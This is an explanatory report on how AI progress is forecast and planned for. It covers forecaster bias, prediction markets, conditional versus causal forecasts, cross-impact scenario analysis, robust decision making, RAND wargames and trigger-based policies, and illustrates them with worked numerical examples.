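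The median LEAP expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems chosen in 2000. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less. In September 2026, less than a year after the panel published these figures, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the problems.

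The same pattern appeared before 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined 38 resolved questions from the institute's 2022 tournament. Forecasters had underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it most.

One likely reason is that careful forecasters rely on long-run trends. On 20 April 2026, the best AI system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 percent reliability. Extending this to the end of the year with a doubling every seven months gives

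1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours.

That equals the LEAP experts' median, and the superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours. The more recent doubling time of four months gives 6.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Todd says his own early forecasts were too slow because he often split the difference between the old trend and the new one. Someone who expects a trend to return to its average will underestimate an accelerating reinforcing loop.

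Some predictions, particularly those from company leaders, expected progress too soon. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that four of five settled high-profile predictions had failed, including one that AI would write 90 percent of code in 2025. But the Ledger selects predictions for their prominence, so they aren't a fair sample. Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that things they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen.

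Whether forecasters guess too high or too low also depends on the quantity being forecast. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, which covers an older contest, found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in compute and in the number of research papers. The many misses in 2025 and 2026 are also less independent than they look, because one unexpectedly fast year can make many forecasts wrong at once.

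Respondents to the AI Digest survey were nearly right about several benchmarks, but the two largest surprises concerned factors outside the laboratory. Respondents badly underestimated revenue, which drives a major feedback loop by helping to pay for chips, and overestimated public concern, which can lead to rules. One survey can't establish a general bias, and opposition to data centres grew rapidly the following year.

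### Prices, thin markets and distant dates

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a contract pays $1, a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30 percent. The forecasting website Metaculus combines people's predictions without trading. According to Sarma and colleagues, such platforms respond to news faster than annual surveys. Metaculus users' median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the site's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others.

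The platforms have a good record overall. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased.

A good overall record can hide such a bias. Suppose a platform gives 1,000 events a 20 percent chance each, and 200 of them happen, which looks perfect. If 50 of the events were about AI and 25 of those happened, the rate for AI was 50 percent. The other 950 events would have happened 18 percent of the time, close enough to 20 percent that few people would notice the problem.

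A prediction market's accuracy also depends on how much traders can earn by correcting wrong prices. A thin market has few traders and little money in it, so one person's order can move the price a long way. A company hoping for lighter rules could push down the price of a contract on AI disasters, and nobody else would earn much by pushing it back up. If officials relied on the distorted price, it could affect policy.

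Distant dates make this worse. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 at the end of 2040 if AI reaches some milestone by then. A trader who is certain the milestone will happen and buys the contract at the end of 2026 expects to earn 67 percent over 14 years, or about 3.7 percent a year. She might do as well with government bonds, so she has little reason to correct a price she knows is wrong.

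Questions that resolve late also leave nobody with a track record. The AI Digest survey gives little support for using one-year questions to identify the best judges of AGI. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected them later. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark results but disagree about whether benchmarks measure progress towards AGI.

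Formal recognition can add further delay. Todd expects the official checks on AI's solution to the Millennium Prize Problem to take up to several years, so a contract that depends on the prize being awarded could stay open long after the mathematics is finished.

### Why a conditional forecast isn't a policy forecast

Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to help officials by asking how timelines would change under different policies. Conditional forecasts are a natural way to do this. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress was rapid up to 2030, and a 2 percent chance if it was slow.

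The experts consider a catastrophe five times as likely in worlds where progress is rapid, but their answers also include the effects of other conditions that may exist in those worlds, such as governments racing one another or having weaker safety rules. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that the comparison can "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress.

The same problem can make a useful policy look harmful. Of 100 hypothetical worlds, 40 have alarming AI progress and 60 have calm progress. Governments pass a rule in 30 of the alarming worlds and 10 of the calm ones. The rule makes an AI milestone less likely in both kinds of world.

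| | Alarming progress | Calm progress | All worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds with the rule | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Chance of the milestone with the rule | 40% | 10% | 32.5% |
| Worlds without the rule | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Chance of the milestone without the rule | 60% | 20% | 26.7% |

With the rule, the milestone happens in 30 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.1 = 13 of 40 worlds, or 32.5 percent. Without it, the milestone happens in 10 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.2 = 16 of 60 worlds, or 26.7 percent. An accurate conditional forecast would show that the milestone is more likely if the rule passes, because governments mostly pass the rule when AI is already advancing fast.

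To find the rule's effect, a forecaster has to compare all 100 worlds with the rule and the same 100 without it. If every government passed the rule, the milestone would happen in

40 × 0.4 + 60 × 0.1 = 22 worlds.

If none did, it would happen in

40 × 0.6 + 60 × 0.2 = 36 worlds.

So the rule lowers the chance from 36 to 22 percent, although the conditional forecasts suggest that it raises the chance by 6 percentage points.

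A market can't settle this with a contract on the rule's effect. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that markets can pay out only on events people can observe, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. The conditional prices would be right if governments decided by lottery whether to adopt the rule, because it would then be equally common in alarming and calm worlds, but few legislatures would agree to a lottery.

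Conditional markets also tend to be thin. If the condition isn't met, the organisers refund the traders. In this example, if a trader studies what happens if the rule passes, her bet would count in only 40 of the 100 worlds.

### Causal diagrams and Bayesian networks

A causal diagram shows what went wrong with the conditional forecast. It has arrows from AI progress to both the rule and the milestone, and another from the rule to the milestone. Because progress is a cause of both, the rule and the milestone tend to occur together even though the rule makes the milestone less likely.

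A Bayesian network adds numbers to such a diagram. Each variable gets a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. To work out what happens if governments impose the rule, a forecaster deletes the arrow from progress to the rule, sets the rule to "yes" and leaves the other tables alone. The two calculations differ only in how they weight the alarming and calm worlds:

- if the rule happens to pass: 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10% = 32.5%
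- if governments impose it everywhere: 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%.

In the conditional forecast, 75 percent of worlds are alarming, because 30 of the 40 worlds with the rule are alarming. In the causal forecast, the share stays at its original 40 percent.

The repair works only if the diagram includes the important common causes. Public hostility to AI, for example, might lead to the rule and also scare off investors. Experts who spoke to Alexander suggested adding many such variables to conditional forecasts. Ten yes-or-no variables have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but feasible for AI forecasters.

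AI forecasters are now good enough at ordinary questions to make this a serious proposal. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of only 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be chance. But AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year before Alexander wrote. Alexander also notes that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

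The institute is now testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to observe both outcomes. This should show whether AI can distinguish causal questions from conditional ones, though a game has far simpler politics than a real legislature.

Adjusting for more variables can also make the answer worse. Suppose the rule works by making training runs smaller. A forecaster who compares only worlds with equally large training runs will conclude that the rule does nothing, because she has removed the effect she wanted to measure. She should adjust for the causes of the rule but not for its effects.

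Feedback loops make that advice hard to follow, because AI progress is both a cause of the rule and an effect of it. A standard Bayesian network can't contain a loop, since each variable's probability table takes that variable's causes as given. Suppose governments pass a rule exactly when progress is alarming, and progress is alarming exactly when there is no rule. Then no combination of the two is consistent, because alarming progress implies a rule, which implies calm progress, which implies no rule, which implies alarming progress.

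The contradiction disappears once the forecaster divides time into steps. Progress is alarming in 2027, so governments pass a rule in 2028. Progress is calm in 2029, so they drop the rule in 2030, and progress is alarming again in 2031. This fits Cunningham and colleagues' definition of a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. The network now has a separate variable for progress in each year, and every arrow points forward in time. To measure the effect of a rule passed in 2028, the forecaster adjusts for progress in 2027 but not in 2029.

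Each year needs its own copy of every variable, so ten yes-or-no variables become 50 over five years. If each has three direct causes, its table needs 2³ = 8 probabilities, and the whole network needs about 400. Using the same tables every year reduces that to about 80, but it assumes that governments will react to AI in 2031 the same way they did in 2027.

The steps also have to be shorter than the reactions they represent. In a network with yearly steps, the launch of Fable 5, the US government's order against it and the order's withdrawal would all fall in one step.

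## How can scenarios help when probabilities are unreliable?

A Bayesian network of AI policy can need hundreds of probabilities, and forecasters have little data for most of them. They may not even agree on which arrows to draw between variables. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders don't know, or can't agree on, how the main forces in a system are related, how likely different values of the key variables are, or how to value the outcomes. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* (2016) adds cases in which people make decisions over time and the system reacts to those decisions, and AI policy has all of these problems.

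Planners can prepare for such a future without first agreeing on probabilities. They can write contrasting scenarios, check whether each one is internally consistent, test policies against many possible futures, or rehearse a crisis.

### Building a set of scenarios

In scenario planning, people choose the factors that matter most and are least certain, combine them in different ways and write a story about each combination. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios that the office made in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The original set had five factors, such as capability, safety and geopolitics, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The office compared the outcomes in pairs and removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then chose five of these.

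The new version has six factors, each scored from 1 to 5, and again five scenarios.

| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Economy and politics |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption; most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | Same | Freely available models nearly match the best; widespread misuse |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work; shared safety standards |
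| Transformation Economy | Same | Large job losses in Britain, with profits mostly going abroad |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | A US–China race in which safety comes second |

The stories link technology with politics. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes compute scarce. Businesses switch to cheaper models that need less compute, the leading developers lose value, and a wider market correction follows. A forecaster who estimated compute, algorithms and investment separately could easily miss that sequence.

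The office left out any action by the UK government so that officials could test their own policies against the scenarios. That is reasonable for the UK, whose rules probably have a modest effect on the world's leading AI labs, but American officials who did the same would leave out one of the main feedback loops.

Other organisations have made similar sets of scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD group of mostly rich countries, describes futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues found too little evidence to rule out any of the four and, like the British office, gave no probabilities. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) covers eight scenarios, including one in which a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt development,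 a balancing loop strong enough to stop progress.

### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis is a more formal way to check whether the parts of a scenario are consistent with each other. A widely used version, cross-impact balance, comes from ZIRIUS, a research centre in Stuttgart. According to ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, people mostly use it to study energy, climate and sustainability.

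Experts first list the possible states of each factor. They then score how strongly each state supports or hinders every state of the other factors, usually from −3 to +3. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, write the total score for state l of factor j as

θ_{j,l}(z) = Σ_{i≠j} C_{i→j}(z_i, l).

Here z is a scenario, z_i is the state of factor i in it, and C is the experts' score for the effect of that state. A scenario is self-consistent if every factor is in its highest-scoring state, with ties allowed.

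An invented example has three factors, each with two states. Policy is light or strict, data are open or restricted, and algorithms are data-hungry or data-efficient. Each state adds 2 points to one state of another factor, and all other scores are zero.

| Current state | State it supports (+2) |
|---|---|
| Light policy | Open data |
| Open data | Data-hungry algorithms |
| Data-hungry algorithms | Strict policy |
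| Strict policy | Restricted data |
| Restricted data | Data-efficient algorithms |
| Data-efficient algorithms | Light policy |

None of the eight combinations is self-consistent. In two of them, the data fit the policy and the algorithms fit the data, but the opposite policy scores higher. With light policy, open data and data-hungry algorithms, strict policy scores 2 and light policy 0. With strict policy, restricted data and data-efficient algorithms, light policy scores 2 and strict policy 0. In the other six combinations, the data don't fit the policy or the algorithms don't fit the data.

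To see what happens instead, an analyst can repeatedly move every factor to its highest-scoring state.

| Step | Policy | Data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Light | Open | Data-hungry |
| 1 | Strict | Open | Data-hungry |
| 2 | Strict | Restricted | Data-hungry |
| 3 | Strict | Restricted | Data-efficient |
| 4 | Light | Restricted | Data-efficient |
| 5 | Light | Open | Data-efficient |
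| 6 | Light | Open | Data-hungry |

After six steps the system is back where it started. A planner who discarded every inconsistent combination would have no scenarios left, even though six of the eight combinations occur in this cycle. The whole path is the useful scenario here, since each row describes only one moment in it.

Suppose policy has inertia, because passing or repealing a law takes effort. The formula leaves out a factor's effect on itself, so the analyst has to add inertia separately. If the existing policy gets 3 extra points, light policy beats strict policy by 3 to 2 even when algorithms are data-hungry. Strict policy likewise stays in place when algorithms are data-efficient. The two stable combinations are then light policy with open data and data-hungry algorithms, and strict policy with restricted data and data-efficient algorithms. If the existing policy gets only 1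 extra point, the cycle continues.

With strong inertia, a brief shock can have a permanent effect. Suppose an AI incident adds 2 points to strict policy for one step. Strict policy then scores 4 to light policy's 3, and data and algorithms adjust to it. Once people have forgotten the incident, strict policy still leads by 3 to 2. A forecaster would therefore need to know how hard the law is to change as well as how likely an incident is.

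The steps have no fixed length, even though a law can take years and a training run can take months. Ross and Ross add time by dividing the years from 2025 to 2050 into five-year periods. They study Germany's energy transition using 15 factors with three possible states each, which allows about 14 million (3¹⁵) combinations. Their program draws the scores at random around the agreed values, adds shocks and produces many possible paths.

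They also replaced the human panel with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which played five experts arguing with one another. This is cheap and leaves a full transcript, but the five experts may share the same errors because one model plays them all. A deeper limit, which Ross and Ross acknowledge, is that their method doesn't model breaks that put the system under new rules. A rapid acceleration in AI might cause such a break, for example if governments that had always reacted slowly began to act within days.

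### Testing a plan against many futures

In robust decision making, analysts start with a proposed policy and look for the conditions under which it fails. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps. People agree on their goals, options and uncertainties. A computer then runs each policy through many plausible futures, and analysts look for what the failures have in common. The decision-makers then either accept the trade-offs or change the policy and start again.

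Lempert (2016), who helped develop the method at RAND, describes its use in planning water supplies on the Colorado River. Analysts tested the existing management plan and adaptive alternatives across 24,000 possible paths, using 26 measures of performance. The method produces a policy and a description of where that policy is vulnerable.

One way to compare policies is by regret, which *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) defines as the difference between the outcome people got and the best one they could have had. The minimax regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In this invented example, a government scores three AI policies out of 100.

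| Policy | Score if progress is slow | Score if progress is fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| Strict rules now | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| Prepare rules, and apply them if warning signs appear | 80 | 55 | 15 |

Preparing is not the best choice in either future, but it is close to the best in both. It also has the highest average score if the probability of fast progress is between 18 and 67 percent. Two officials who put that probability at 20 and 65 percent could therefore choose the same policy without settling their disagreement.

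Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends robust decision making for AI. He argues that if a policy depends on a forecast, people either get stuck arguing about the forecast or adopt a plan that fails when the forecast is wrong. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* similarly favours generating thousands of scenarios over preparing for the one to three most likely. Existing simulation models could generate these scenarios by varying the strength of the feedback loops. But policy doesn't respond to AI in these models, so even thousands of runs wouldn't reveal a plan that fails because of how governments react.

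### Rehearsing a crisis

Wargames add what the simulations leave out by having people play decision-makers in an invented crisis. The organisers record what the players choose and why. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises last two hours. Girven, who works on them, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one of these games. Players first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support.

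The players often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules, and looked for ways to give labs access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. News of a rival's plan therefore led them to increase the supply of both compute and data, a reinforcing loop set off by an expectation. But players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China, so the same news could start either a reinforcing loop or a balancing one, depending on who was advising the president.

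Their advice also depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. A forecaster who estimates delays from the usual pace of legislation may therefore underestimate how quickly the government would react in a crisis.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be useful under either approach.

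These games are good at revealing missing information and unprepared institutions, but they can't supply probabilities. If five of six groups relax energy rules, that doesn't mean a real government has an 83 percent chance of doing so. The players don't face voters or lobbyists, and their decisions depend partly on which crisis the organisers choose.

### Plans with triggers

An adaptive plan sets out what to do now, what to watch and what to reconsider if a warning sign appears. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines if AI either completes several-week software projects without help or automates more than half of AI research. They would also track novel reasoning, economic productivity, the cost of training runs and abilities that matter for national security.

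They don't want these signs to set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. The drawback is that officials can ignore a sign that doesn't commit them to any action.

Mengesha wants firmer commitments. Labs already have internal policies with thresholds that require stronger safeguards, but he notes that these policies treat each hazard separately. They don't cover combined hazards, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory. He proposes a public registry in which labs, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act and what they would do. They could post bonds they would lose if they failed to act.

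A sensible compromise would be to make cheap, reversible steps such as extra testing automatic and leave expensive ones to judgment. False alarms would then do less damage to the system's credibility. Mengesha identifies lost credibility as a major consequence of badly set triggers.

A trigger works only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose the danger begins when AI can complete tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every d months and a response takes R months, the trigger can be no higher than

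2,000 / 2^(R/d) hours.

Over the long run, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete has doubled about every seven months. But the Government Office for Science cites METR figures of 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026 (at a 50 percent success rate), which implies a doubling about every three months.

| Time needed to respond | Highest safe trigger, doubling every 7 months | Highest safe trigger, doubling every 3 months |
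|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1,490 hours (37 working weeks) | 1,000 hours (25 weeks) |
| 1 year | 610 hours (15 weeks) | 125 hours (3 weeks) |
| 3 years | 57 hours (1.4 weeks) | About 30 minutes |

If "several" means two or three, RAND's trigger of several weeks would leave about a year to respond, even on the faster trend. That is far too late for a law that takes three years to pass. On that trend, work on such a law should have started when AI could do half-hour tasks, a point it passed long before February 2026. If AI speeds up its own development, there is even less time.

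Very fast progress can also change which policy is most robust. We can add a third future to the regret example, in which AI advances before anyone can react to the warning signs. In that future, waiting scores 10, strict rules 70 and preparing 15. The largest regret from preparing rises from 15 to 55, so strict rules, with a largest regret of 40, become the better choice. A government that relies on triggers therefore accepts the risk that AI will advance too fast for it to react.

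Governments can improve their odds by responding faster, either by drafting rules in advance or by using powers they already have, as the US government did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring AI more the way financial traders monitor markets than through annual reviews. They accept that many of their proposed preparations would come too late if AGI arrives within a few years, so they recommend starting immediately with whatever can be done quickly.

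Triggers can also affect what labs report. Labs hold the best data on how much of their research AI has automated, and Sarma and colleagues note that labs may be reluctant to share it for fear of regulation. If a government plans to act when that share reaches 50 percent, a lab has a reason to report 45 percent instead, and the reason is stronger the more the government plans to do.

Leicht (2024) argues in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that lulls in AI progress make politicians complacent while chips keep getting cheaper, so progress afterwards can be explosive. A government that dismantled its monitoring during a lull would be least prepared for the rebound. Leicht therefore recommends giving regulators lasting expertise and access to AI systems, which would help whether or not progress is smooth. Policymakers call such measures "no-regrets" actions.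 The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting at which two members of Congress discussed such actions with experts from RAND and elsewhere.

### Do scenarios mislead people?

A detailed story can seem more likely than it is. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations for any reason. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was, and this group gave the higher probability. That can't be right, since a break for any reason includes a break after an invasion. A story with five steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, has only a 33 percent chance of happening in full. Adding a sixth such step may make the story more convincing, but it lowers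 the chance to 26 percent.

Scenario planners usually reply that they offer several contrasting stories and no probabilities. This helps, but a minister with a limited budget still has to decide how much each future matters. She may treat five scenarios as equally likely, which gives Take-Off 20 percent. If Take-Off had been split into two versions, she would give them a combined 33 percent. Using the scenarios to find where a plan fails is safer, because each one only has to be plausible.

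Scenario sets can also leave out what happens. Six factors with five scores each allow 15,625 combinations, and the Government Office for Science wrote about five. The lowest score on its capability scale for 2030 describes AI that "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". The office published this in June 2026, and three months later OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem. For mathematics at least, the two scenarios with the lowest capability already looked too pessimistic. AI has also moved well past the level at which it stalls in the first scenario by Hobbs and colleagues, who used information up to October 2025.

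Planners can revise their scenarios, as the British office did, and a computer can generate combinations that no one in a workshop would think of. But the computer only varies what someone has put into the model, so its scenarios can leave out the same surprises that the model's builders missed.

It is harder to tell whether scenarios lead to better decisions. The Government Office for Science says departments across government have used its earlier set of scenarios, which shows there is demand for them but doesn't show that decisions improved. *WhatIf* (2026) reports that experts have often made little use of tools for planning under deep uncertainty because the tools don't match how they reason. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that when uncertainty is this deep, predictions can undermine trust and lead to bad decisions. That is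 a good reason to try other methods, but it isn't evidence that they work.

Organisers could test whether scenarios help by giving them to some randomly chosen planning teams and an ordinary forecast to others, then checking a year later whose plans had coped better with events. They could also ask forecasters for the probability that AI will cross each trigger within the year. Nobody can score a scenario about 2030 yet, but these forecasts would show within months whether the planners were watching the right signs.
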